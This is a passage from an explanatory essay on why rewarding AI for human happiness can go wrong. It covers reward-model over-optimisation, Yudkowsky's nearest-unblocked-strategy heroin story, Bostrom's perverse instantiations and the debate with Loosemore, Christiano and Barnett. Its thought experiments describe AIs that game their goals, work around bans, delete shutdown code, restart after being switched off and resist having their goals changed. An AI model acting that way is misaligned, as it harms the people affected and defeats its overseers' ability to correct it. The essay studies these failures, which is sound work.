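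Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. Making the language model larger didn't make over-optimisation worse, but the researchers tried only two sizes. They thought that *α* reflects regressional Goodhart and that *β* mostly reflects extremal Goodhart. With ordinary noise alone, the gold score would keep rising for ever, as in the bell-curve calculation, so something else must have made it fall. They suggest that answer length might be one cause. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

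This is the best direct evidence for the turning point, but the gold model was itself a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment couldn't detect failures that both models shared. The language models were also too weak to manipulate their judge deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can.

Kwa and colleagues later looked for the cause of the fall. They ran two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and examined the distribution of scores. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores and found none large enough to matter. By their theorem, light-tailed errors that are independent of the target shouldn't cause over-optimisation. They conclude that the errors in Gao's experiment were probably not independent,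 and that the features that raised scores undeservedly also made the answers worse. But they couldn't search every possible text, and OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

A small error in a reward model may be enough to make it dangerous, as it was in the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues.

### Sampling a face and maximising one

The argument so far assumes that the AI searches for whatever scores highest, but many successful AI systems don't work this way. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, has pointed out that programs learned to draw human faces without leaving out anything important, although nobody could have written down a definition of a face. Perhaps AI can learn human values in the same way.

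A face classifier scores images by how much they resemble a face. If a program searches for the most face-like image possible by adjusting pixels to maximise that score, the result tends to be a nightmarish pattern that nothing in the classifier's training data ruled out.

Face generators, however, learn the distribution of real faces and draw samples from it, so a typical sample is an ordinary face. With one well-known generator, even the most probable setting of its random inputs gives a normal face. An AI that planned by sampling from the kinds of help people give one another would propose a birthday party or a lift to the hospital, and hardly ever electrodes. *Embedded Agency* likewise says that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimising too hard leaves the typical range.

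An AI with a learned concept of pleasure won't necessarily end up wireheading people, because the concept does damage only when something searches for its maximum. But people rarely want typical results from a powerful AI. They want an unusually good essay or a cure that nobody has thought of, and the obvious way to get one is to produce many candidates and keep the best, which is called best-of-*n* sampling. Every candidate in Gao's experiment was an ordinary sample from a language model, and selecting among enough of them still lowered the gold score.

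Some defenders of sampling answer that developers can train the generator and the scorer together, so that the scorer stays accurate as the plans become more unusual. This might work. Gao and colleagues found improvement with larger reward models and more data, which is some evidence for it. But the scorer would have to be reliable about plans unlike any that people have tried, and recognising typical cases is much easier than staying accurate while an optimiser searches for the scorer's mistakes. Developers could also limit the search, though this would somewhat reduce what the AI can achieve.

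### Agents that don't maximise their concepts

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raises a different doubt, about what training puts into an agent. His view, called shard theory, is that reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to it, and that a trained agent does not necessarily seek reward. An agent that earned reward by pleasing people might therefore end up with separate drives, or shards, each active in certain situations. One might lead it to comfort people who are crying, and another to help people finish what they have started. Such an agent could also have an accurate concept of pleasure without ever looking for the policy that scores highest on it.

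Turner illustrates the difference with two children, one who cares about working hard and one who cares about getting a high evaluation from his mother. Only the second has a reason to look for ways to fool her. Similarly, an agent that cares about the people in front of it could foresee that heroin would maximise its pleasure score and still reject the plan because its other drives weigh against the plan.

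In shard theory, exploration also matters because training can strengthen only what an agent has done. An agent that never supplied heroin during training was never rewarded for it, so it may have no drive to supply it when the opportunity arises.

This objection is weaker against designs that maximise explicitly, such as Hibbard's. A program that compares plans by predicted score will choose the electrode if that plan scores highest, regardless of the program's habits. Developers have reason to build such programs because planning ahead works.

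Over-optimisation also doesn't require an agent that thinks about its score. Reinforcement learning pushed Gao's language models past the peak whether or not they had anything resembling a goal, because the training process itself searched for high-scoring outputs. If a model hands out heroin even occasionally during training and scores well for it, training will make that behaviour more common. It is also unclear what happens to an agent's drives as it becomes more capable. They might stay balanced, or the agent might resolve conflicts between them by adopting a single measure of what matters, which would bring back the original problem.

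People are the best example of the kind of agent Turner describes, and their behaviour gives evidence for both sides. Most people know that heroin is supposed to feel wonderful and have no intention of trying it, because they care about other things. But those who do try it had jobs, friends and plans too, and a large minority of them come to put the drug ahead of these.

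## Why banning particular means leaves the problem in place

If the builders notice that their AI is planning to supply heroin, they can add a penalty for heroin to its goal and leave everything else alone. Yudkowsky argues that patches like this, whether penalties or prohibitions, tend to fail in a predictable way, because the AI moves to the most similar option that the patch doesn't cover. He calls this the nearest unblocked strategy.

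### The heroin story

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of human happiness. He makes several assumptions in the programmers' favour. The AI's concept of happiness is narrow enough that it won't build the smallest possible brains and make those happy. The programmers can see its plans before it acts, it doesn't deceive them, and for most of the story they can edit its goal.

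At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged and give it more computing power. It comes to understand the world better, thinks of giving people heroin, and starts planning how to do it. The programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI gives heroin to humans.

The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to give people cocaine. The programmers add a penalty for each substance on the official schedule of prohibited drugs. The AI then considers how to invent a drug that isn't on the list. After some work, the programmers stop this with a broader penalty for forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug.

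Next the AI plans to build a separate machine to give out heroin, because the machine's actions wouldn't count as the AI's own. The programmers extend the penalty to machines in general, so the AI plans to pay people to give out the heroin. The programmers then penalise anyone, human or machine, who gives people happiness-producing drugs against their will. They have to adjust this patch so that the AI doesn't try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals. The AI then plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily, so the programmers penalise AIs that persuade people to use drugs.

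The AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems to be fixed. It keeps getting smarter until nobody can change its goal against its will. It then finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extremely high levels of their own opiates, and look after their twitching bodies so that they stay happy. The bans don't cover this because it doesn't involve giving anyone a drug.

The AI in the story chooses heroin only because of its score, and would give it up at once for anything that scored higher. In the words of an earlier version of the article on the LessWrong wiki, "it is not secretly an evil genie", and it isn't trying to get round the programmers out of spite.

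The trouble with the hospitals is a side effect of broadening a ban. A ban on the AI's own actions limits only what the AI does, but a penalty for an event, whoever causes it, also gives the AI a reason to stop other people from causing it.

### What a penalty does to the scores

Yudkowsky describes the pattern as a recursion. In round *i*, the AI maximises a goal *Uᵢ*, and the best option it can carry out, *Xᵢ*, is one that the programmers dislike. They devise a penalty *Pᵢ* meant to exclude *Xᵢ* and everything like it, which gives the AI a new goal:

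*Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ*

Here *Pᵢ* is 100 for every option the ban covers and 0 for all others. The AI then chooses something acceptable. When it next gains new options, *Uᵢ₊₁* has a new optimum, *Xᵢ₊₁*, just outside the ban, and the programmers need another penalty.

Suppose ordinary help scores 10, giving people heroin 90, giving them cocaine 85, paying a nurse to give them heroin 80 and advertising heroin 70. Later, the AI learns to alter people's brain chemistry, which scores 95. The table shows what it chooses as bans are added.

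| Latest ban | The AI's choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Heroin | 90 |
| Giving people heroin | Cocaine | 85 |
| Giving people cocaine | Paying a nurse to give heroin | 80 |
| Paying others to give drugs | Advertising heroin | 70 |
| Persuading people to use drugs | Ordinary help | 10 |
| No new ban, but a wider option set | Altering brain chemistry | 95 |

Each ban works on the option it covers. Banning heroin, for example, lowers its score to −10, and the AI never again plans to administer it directly. But the ban doesn't change the scores or order of the options it doesn't cover. It also misleads the programmers into thinking they are making progress, because the score of the AI's highest-scoring plan falls steadily from 90 to 10 before it jumps to 95.

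"Nearest" is therefore a slightly misleading word. The AI takes the highest-scoring option that remains, whether or not it resembles the last one. The options usually do resemble each other, because anything that affects the brain as heroin does will score close to heroin's 90 points. Altering brain chemistry, for example, is a lot like heroin, though it is nothing like the advertising campaign that the programmers banned last.

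Making the penalties larger doesn't help. A penalty has to push the banned option's score below that of ordinary help, so for heroin anything over 80 is enough. If the programmers subtracted a million, altering brain chemistry would still score 95. A huge penalty can also make the AI useless when it isn't sure what the ban covers. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that making somebody coffee counts as giving them a psychoactive drug. With a penalty of a million, the expected penalty for making coffee is 100 points, far more than the pleasure it gives, so the AI won't make any.

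### What the bans have to cover

Options outside the bans keep their original scores. So, ties aside, the AI will choose something acceptable only if the bans cover every bad option that scores higher than the best acceptable one, which scores 10 in the example. That includes bad options that neither the AI nor the programmers have thought of yet.

Banning almost all of the bad options isn't enough. Suppose 1,000 bad options score higher than ordinary help, and the bans cover a random 990 of them. The AI will pick the highest-scoring of the other ten, which on average ranks about 91st out of the original 1,000. So even with 99% of the bad options banned, the AI will typically still carry out one from the top tenth.

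Real bans work better than banning options one at a time because they cover whole classes of options. But somebody has to think of each class, and people are most likely to overlook options unlike anything anyone has done before.

The programmers could make their bans very broad and accept losing some good options. But this lowers *a*, so the bans must cover more bad options. Suppose the best acceptable option is a new antidepressant that scores 14, and flattering people all day scores 12. While the antidepressant is available, the AI chooses it over flattery. If the programmers ban all mood-altering drugs, the best acceptable option is ordinary help, which scores 10, so the AI starts flattering people.

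The programmers could also keep adding bans indefinitely if the AI always let them. Yudkowsky grants that his story might end without disaster if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users, hid nothing from them and accepted their edits. But people would then be safe because the AI consulted them, and programmers can't easily use bans to make it do that either.

Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives the example of a shutdown button. The AI deletes the shutdown code, because it can achieve more of its goal if it stays on. The programmers add a penalty for deleting the code or preventing a shutdown, so the AI writes a program that restarts it afterwards. They penalise running after a shutdown, and the AI builds a second agent to pursue its goal while it is off. An AI with almost any goal could have a reason to avoid being switched off, so this problem would remain even if happiness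 were easy to define.

### Bostrom's sequence of smiles

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a similar sequence, which the legal scholar John Danaher recounts for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. It paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent smiles, which is less work. When the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the motor cortex that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

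Bostrom calls these results perverse instantiations, meaning that the AI achieves its goal in a way its programmers never intended. He thinks his examples are a tiny sample, and that there may be others no human could currently think of.

Only one of the repairs in his sequence is a ban. The programmers forbid the AI to manipulate facial muscles directly, which fails because the AI can still move them through the brain. When the programmers replace smiles with happiness, they change the goal itself, but the new goal is still wrong.

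The version in *Patch resistance* goes further. After the AI proposes to fix people's lips in a smile with metal pins, the programmers redefine the goal as the kind of brain state that usually produces smiles. The AI learns the concept of pleasure correctly and proposes heroin. The programmers exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes genetically modifying people to produce more of their own opiates. When they explain that people should experience events that naturally cause happiness, the AI proposes to put everybody in the Matrix, the simulated world of the 1999 film.

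These programmers are learning as they go. Their goal starts with the outward signs of pleasure, then becomes felt pleasure, and then requires that the pleasure come from the right sort of experience. In the four-feature example, the goal moves roughly from "signs alone" to "felt pleasure alone" and then to "pleasure with believed achievement", which the experience machine satisfies. They might think of adding real achievement next, but nothing guarantees that they will do so before the AI can build the simulation.

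Bostrom's book also explains why programmers can't write "happiness" directly into the code. Any definition has to end in terms that the programming language contains, such as mathematical operators and addresses in the computer's memory. A network can learn happiness from examples instead, and developers can train a second network to recognise whatever they want to ban. But the ban then relies on a learned concept too, with the same weaknesses. A network that learns what "giving someone a drug" means from examples full of pills, needles and doctors may not recognise that a genetic modification counts. The AI can look for plans that exploit the errors of both networks, scoring high on pleasure without triggering the ban.

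A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested that one broad ban would prevent every perverse instantiation. For example, an AI would be told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone, disturbing the world or preventing it "from going on as usual". The commenter argued that if an AI could not understand this condition, we would have no reason to think it understood "make 10 paperclips" either.

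Limiting how much an AI may change the world works better for paperclips than for happiness. An AI can make ten paperclips while changing almost nothing else, but to make people happy it has to change their lives. A cure for depression, for example, would change millions of lives. The programmers would have to specify which changes are acceptable, which they were unable to do in the first place.

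### When bans are enough

Yudkowsky doesn't think that every ban fails. He expects the nearest unblocked strategy to keep recurring when three conditions hold.

To get around a ban on one route to a high score, the AI has to search for options that meet some criterion, for instance by ranking plans by their consequences. Such a search may find another route. An agent with the separate drives that Turner describes might not look for a substitute for heroin at all.

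The search domain also has to be too rich for the programmers to check completely. Tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, so if a program is penalised for playing in the centre, we can check that none of the other eight is strategically almost the same. Programmers can't check everything that might give a person pleasure.

Finally, the programmers must lack an exact specification of what they want. Chess is too complicated for anybody to list all the good moves, but checkmate has an exact definition, so a program that searches for checkmate doesn't need an endless list of banned moves. Yudkowsky contrasts such a program with an early chess program that keeps throwing away its queen on the right-hand edge of the board because it is bad at judging consequences. If its programmers forbid that, it might throw the queen away on the left-hand edge for the same reason.

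A list of bans can therefore be adequate for a machine with few options. If a dispensing machine can supply only twelve medicines, its builders can consider each one and ban those that a patient mustn't have. The happiness machine meets all three conditions, unless somebody can say exactly what makes a life go well.

### The complexity of value

Arbital's *Complexity of value* gives reasons to think that nobody can do this briefly. Its thesis is that an AI would need a goal containing a large amount of information to act well without further human guidance. The relevant measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can print them, but printing a telephone directory takes a long program.

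The article begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, achievement, adventure and a good reputation. Even if we reduced the list by saying that people want freedom, for example, because it makes them happy, an AI that maximised happiness would drop freedom, as it would friendship, as soon as it found a more efficient source of happiness.

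Yudkowsky supports the thesis with three narrower claims, one of which is that what we want consists of many facts that don't follow from each other. He imagines someone trying to teach an AI what "worthwhile happiness" is. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. The teacher explains that apparent relationships should be real ones, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer requires information that the previous answers didn't contain.

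Yudkowsky also argues that no short formula captures all these facts. He compares them to strings of data, which can rarely be compressed. Almost no string of 1,000 bytes, for example, can be shortened to 990. This is true of strings picked at random, but human values aren't random. Evolution and culture produced them, and some complicated-looking things, such as the motions of the planets, turn out to have simple explanations. Yudkowsky makes a better argument when he cites the many attempts to reduce all value to one principle, as Jeremy Bentham tried to do with pleasure. Most philosophers reject those attempts, although a hedonist would say that Bentham succeeded.

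His last claim, the fragility of value, is that a small omission can ruin the result. If the full specification took 1,000 bytes, an AI that had only 950 of them might produce none of the value rather than 95% of it. For example, it might understand everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to experience it. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. It also suggests that if a future preserved all our values except novelty, people might replay one perfect experience for ever.

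How fragile value is depends on how its parts combine. The person with four goods who ended up with 10 units of pleasure and nothing else had a well-being of 10 out of a possible 20, because the four goods were added together. If they had been multiplied, her well-being would have been zero. Multiplication seems to fit the case without a conscious observer, since nothing else in a life matters to someone who can't experience anything. Other omissions may do much less harm, as a future without adventure would be worse but probably not worthless.

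Even without the strongest version of the fragility claim, complexity helps explain why patches keep failing. If the programmers' aim has many parts and the AI's goal has only a few, the best plan for the AI's goal is unlikely to be the best plan for theirs. A ban removes that plan but doesn't supply the missing parts, so the AI's next choice is likely to be wrong too.

*Patch resistance* compares this with an earlier period of AI research, when programmers tried to represent everyday reasoning in formal logic. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, which could also have set it off. Logic handled such exceptions badly, so researchers kept adding special rules. Causal models later solved the problem by representing the burglar and the earthquake as two possible causes of the alarm. A seemingly endless supply of exceptions can therefore mean that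 researchers haven't yet found the right structure, though Yudkowsky doubts that value has a simple structure of this kind.

People may underestimate the difficulty because goodness feels simple. Arbital's *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property* suggests that our brains work out how good something is and present us with a single impression. It then seems easy to tell an AI to produce high-value happiness and not the weird low-value kind. Similarly, "poisonous" is one word that people use without effort, but the set of molecules it covers has an extremely complicated boundary.

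An AI that had fully learned the boundary between high and low value would need only one ban, on anything of low value. This would work because it would cover every bad option, including those nobody had thought of. The LessWrong wiki calls this "full coverage" and describes it as something that may be possible but that nobody yet knows how to build. Such a ban would also make the rest of the goal nearly redundant, since an AI that could recognise everything of low value could aim for high value instead of happiness.

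One commenter on the complexity article doubted that the thesis makes much practical difference. The commenter argued that even people who were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible would not be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular definition of that goal. Someone replied that the problem could also affect much smaller tasks, such as getting an AI to paint all the cars pink without covering galaxies with pink cars. Both are probably right. We have reason to distrust a fixed goal even if our values are simple, but if they are complex, we will also find more mistakes to correct.

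### Drug law as a test

Yudkowsky points out that people sometimes behave like the AI in his story. When a law prohibits a profitable practice, businesses often switch to the most similar one that is still technically legal. Drug law is an especially close comparison, because the makers of new drugs also try to produce a particular effect on the brain without matching a legal definition.

In the 2010s American authorities banned several chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl by name, and sellers introduced others. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned the whole family, defining it by molecular structure. Around 2019, laboratories began to find nitazenes in the drug supply, opioids that a Swiss company had developed in the 1950s. Nitazenes act on the same brain receptors as fentanyl, but the ban didn't cover them because their structure is different.

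This looks very like a nearest unblocked strategy, but it doesn't prove that the ban caused the switch. China, where many of these drugs came from, also banned the fentanyl family in 2019, and suppliers may have had other reasons to try something new. Ordinary fentanyl also remained far more common than nitazenes, even though street sales were illegal throughout. Drug dealers can break the law, but the AI in the story always takes its penalties into account, so in that respect it has a stronger reason to look for a substitute.

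The United Kingdom tried to end the cycle by banning drugs according to their effect. Its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 prohibits the supply of almost anything that people take to alter their mental state, so slightly changing a drug's chemical structure doesn't avoid the ban. Shops largely stopped selling "legal highs" openly, though street dealers continued to sell some of the same drugs. The Act counts against the most pessimistic reading of Yudkowsky's argument because it shows that people can sometimes ban options that nobody has invented yet.

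The Act has exemptions, however, because alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and many medicines also alter people's mental state. Parliament could keep the list fairly short because it was regulating substances and didn't need to define a good life. It also had no reason to worry about electrodes or altered genes, which people don't consume.

The happiness machine's programmers can't copy this approach so easily. Parliament could ban an effect because it didn't need dealers to produce that effect in some other way. The programmers want the AI to produce pleasure, so they can't ban everything that produces it. They would have to list the acceptable sources of pleasure as exemptions, and getting that list right is as hard as saying what they wanted in the first place.

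### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human judgements, replied in the comments on the Arbital article about unblocked strategies. He agreed that the plan in the story would fail, but doubted that anybody would ever build a system to maximise something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that "looks totally doomed". He saw such penalties as one example of an ad hoc proxy for human values. He argued that people who want something they can't define explicitly have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition.

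Christiano therefore treated the heroin story as an argument against a whole type of design, and expected reasonable researchers to be working on other types. He suspected that a researcher who says unblocked strategies aren't a problem may not expect advanced AI to pursue explicit goals. He wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed.

Yudkowsky thought that advanced AIs would choose actions by their consequences, or at least maximise something over a rich set of options, and suggested that Christiano might disagree. He expected Christiano to cite approval agents, which take the actions their overseer would rate most highly, as a counterexample. He replied that approval agents would also turn out to maximise something once somebody worked out the design in more detail. He promised to state in the article that the problem depends on this kind of search and on values that nobody can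 specify exactly.

Christiano is right that the programmers in the story are unusually slow to learn, since most people would have started to doubt the goal itself by the time they had banned heroin, cocaine and a list of other drugs. But sensible developers can also end up relying on patches. Yudkowsky worries that commercial pressure will lead them to fix whatever is visibly wrong with today's system, and that a system patched until it works will fail again when it becomes much more capable. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward is more flexible than a list of bans, but it also relies on people noticing each problem while they can still fix it.

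Approval agents may avoid the problem if they choose among a few ordinary plans. If they compare a million, the overseer is likely to approve at least one bad plan by mistake, which is also the problem with best-of-*n* sampling.

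## Whether a system that understands people would avoid the mistake

The AI in the heroin story knows enough about brains to redesign them, yet it never takes the programmers' string of bans as a hint about what they want. Many people find this hard to believe, because a machine that could rewire everybody's brain would have to understand people extremely well. Anyone with that understanding would know that people who ask for happiness aren't asking for heroin, so the AI presumably wouldn't give it to them.

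### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard made this objection in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), after Yudkowsky had asked for comments on a draft chapter that used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure. Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. He wrote that the prediction about smiley faces assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and that face recognition systems were already identifying particular people in surveillance video.

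Yudkowsky (2006) answered by email that people tend to judge a machine's stupidity by how far its behaviour is from what they want. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the photographs in the tank story, would still have learned to recognise the weather. He added that no separate AI reads the code and rejects it if it does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." He also didn't expect Hibbard's machine to learn from people's disapproval in time. Early on, it can't make microscopic smiley faces, so nobody can tell it that they don't count. Once it can, a vast number of tiny smiles will outweigh its programmers' frowns.

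Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a similar doubt in the comments on *Magical Categories*. Yudkowsky again answered that noticing a difference doesn't tell a system how to classify it, as with the smile of someone who has had half his face burned off. Deeper concepts don't determine the classification either, because an apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good, and each description groups it with different things.

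Yudkowsky added that Hibbard's reply counts against Hibbard's own design. The machine gets its reinforcement from smiles. If it never confuses smiles with happiness, it will correctly identify smiles as the source of its reinforcement and keep pursuing them.

### The maverick nanny

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Richard Loosemore, 2014) develops the objection into a full argument. It responds to predictions like Gary Marcus's, in the *New Yorker*, that a computer built to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Muehlhauser had similarly suggested that a superintelligence might rewire people so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed such a plan.

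His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI that could force everybody onto the drip would have to be extremely intelligent.
2. An AI that intelligent would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, its information goes out of date, its probability estimates contain errors, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short.
3. If people violently object to a plan that is meant to benefit them, and the programmers say it results from a design error, this is strong evidence that the reasoning behind the plan went wrong.
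4. To carry on regardless, the AI would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
5. No coherent, intelligent system could know that it is fallible and also act on that doctrine.
6. So an AI that was able to impose the drip wouldn't do it.

Loosemore goes further and predicts that an AI with this contradiction in its design would notice it and redesign itself. It would become what he calls a swarm relaxation intelligence, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Such a system has no single goal statement that can ruin everything if it is wrong. He points out that people are about seven billion working examples of this design, while there are no examples of a generally intelligent machine that reasons by explicit logic and maximises a utility function. In a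 later version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says more cautiously that the redesign would make the AI "(probably) safer".

Loosemore also attacks Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI might rewire its programmers' brains so that they approve of its code. He asks why an AI that has to check with its programmers before it acts would rewire them before asking. His objection holds if the builders implement the check as a rule that blocks every action until the programmers have answered. But Yudkowsky was describing an AI that tries to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, and rewiring them is a very effective way to do that.

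Part of the dispute is about the word "intelligent". Loosemore complains that his opponents apply it to any system that is good at optimising, and he thinks a system that ignored people's obvious protests wouldn't deserve it. He may be right, but such a system could put people on a dopamine drip whether or not they called it intelligent.

### What the protests would tell the AI

The argument's weakest point is the move from the third premise to the fourth. One commenter in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* suggested that Loosemore had confused doubt about beliefs with doubt about goals. An AI could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still have no way to conclude that its goal was mistaken. In the commenter's example, the goal is to make people's brain chemistry as close as possible to a state taken from the training data. When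 people protest, the AI learns that they dislike the plan, which it had probably predicted, but not that their brain chemistry will be any further from the target.

Loosemore's argument may rule out the dopamine drip, but it doesn't rule out heroin. If Robinson and Berridge are right, dopamine produces wanting rather than pleasure, so a nanny AI that gave people dopamine to please them would be making a factual mistake. An AI that knew it was fallible would listen to patients who complained of anxiety and craving, and would correct the mistake by switching them to opioids such as heroin.

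Loosemore told such critics that they were only repeating the position his paper had attacked. Another participant in the discussion defended him on different grounds, arguing that engineers have no reason to wall off an AI's goals from what it learns. They could do it, just as they could build a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button, but it would take extra effort to make something worse. This is a better argument than the one about incoherence. If engineers connect an AI's goals to its knowledge in the right way, what it learns about people's intentions will change what it pursues. But somebody has to build that connection, because intelligence alone doesn't create it.

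Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's view with the slogan "The genie knows, but doesn't care." He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, perhaps better than they did, but argued that this knowledge would affect its behaviour only if its goal referred to what they meant. MIRI's research agenda compares this to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction. They don't then decide that contraception is wrong.

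The obvious remedy is to give the AI the goal of doing what its makers mean. Bensinger thought this might be possible but would be hard, because the makers have to put the goal into an early version of the AI, before there is a superintelligence to help them. That version may be too simple to understand the phrase "what we mean". If the makers get the goal slightly wrong, the AI will eventually understand their mistake but have no reason to correct it.

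People may also disagree about what they mean. In *[SEQ RERUN] Magical Categories*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader asked why an AI would be smart enough to drug everyone with soma, the happiness drug in *Brave New World*, before it was smart enough to see that soma-happiness isn't happiness. Another replied that people can't agree on which pleasures are the real kind, citing watching football, taking ecstasy and reading *Fifty Shades of Grey* as disputed cases. Even an AI that understood people perfectly would find that they disagree. That is a problem for borderline pleasures, but less of one for compulsory heroin, which hardly anyone would defend.

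### Armstrong's conjecture

Armstrong thinks that understanding the world could help earlier, while the AI is still working out what its goal is. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he imagines an AI trained on videos of happy people, with lower rewards for videos of sad people. The interpretation that best fits this data is that the videos themselves matter, and an AI that adopted it would fill the universe with videos of happy people. Armstrong calls this a wireheaded solution, although it doesn't involve stimulating anyone's brain.

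But an AI with a good model of the world also knows that people outside the videos are sometimes happy and sometimes sad. Armstrong conjectures that "actual humans being happy" would therefore be among the simplest readings of the data. He ranks it below the reading about videos, but far above any that connects the data to share prices or the moons of Jupiter.

Armstrong's reasoning depends on the AI already having the concept of a happy person. Describing one from scratch would take an enormous amount of information, but an AI that has the concept only needs to point to it. Suppose pointing to the videos takes 10 bits and pointing to happy people takes 13, and the AI halves the probability of an interpretation for each extra bit. It will then consider happy people eight times less likely than the videos to be the intended target of its training. If the builders can rule out the videos, though,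 happy people may become the most likely interpretation. Armstrong expects ruling out the videos to be relatively easy, at least if the world doesn't change too much.

He said he strongly believed the conjecture but had not proved it. If it is true, it greatly weakens the shadow argument, but it doesn't rule out heroin, because someone who has just taken heroin is an actual human and may well be happy for the moment. The conjecture offers a way to get from pictures of happiness to happiness itself, but that doesn't help if happiness is the wrong thing to maximise.

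### Barnett's argument from language models

Bensinger's point about timing has weakened since language models arrived. These models could discuss happiness sensibly in ordinary English well before any AI was powerful enough to resist correction, so builders can now specify a goal using a system that understands the phrase "what we mean".

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues should think AI alignment is easier than they used to. He accepts that they always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that they thought it would be hard to make an AI care about them. But he says they also expected it to be hard to produce an explicit function that people could consult to find out how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understands values doesn't provide this, because it might lie or stay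 silent. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get an answer about as sensible as an average person's.

This would be a large improvement for the happiness machine. The builders could ask a language model whether each plan would give people good lives, instead of scoring plans by smiles or pleasure. A model that has read about addiction and Nozick will very probably reject wired smiles, heroin and compulsory experience machines, so it would get every row of the four-feature table right.

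Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. In his view, the complexity of value matters because it makes this harder, as there is much more than a single bit of information to get into the preferences.

Another critic in the same discussion pointed out that it is easy to write a short program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. The program would give human-level moral judgements, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share all its knowledge. That would make the model a much more useful adviser, but the AI would still need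 goals that led it to use the advice.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, objected that Barnett's standard was too low. A model may know what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but it is much harder to identify something that stays good when a superintelligence optimises for it. Soares doubted that people could do this directly either. Barnett thought it unreasonable to ask for more than human-level judgement. But the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured supports Soares, since a language model that scores plans for making people happy could fail in the same way as their reward models.

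Barnett's opponents can't just assume that models know about human values without caring about them. In a separate post, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he conceded that GPT-4's apparent ethics could be fake, but found it more plausible that its training generalised well. Vojta Kovarik, who otherwise sided with Yudkowsky, said that current models do care about our preferences, but worried that more powerful ones might not do so robustly. They might also care about other things, generalise to maximising approval, or break down under much more optimisation. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could, without relying on extra filters, make models that users couldn't trick out of their safety training.

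### What models represent as happiness

Researchers can now look for a concept of happiness inside a model instead of relying only on its answers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over the "happy" stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a pattern specific to happiness, called a vector.

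This vector responds to more than the word "happy". For example, it became active when a user mentioned a daughter's first steps without naming any emotion. The model has evidently learned something much better than the outward signs Hibbard's face-reader would have learned.

The vectors also affect the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then added the "blissful" vector while the model was reading about some of the activities, which raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, that is enough to raise the chance of the model choosing an activity from 50% to about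 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered their scores by an average of 303 points.

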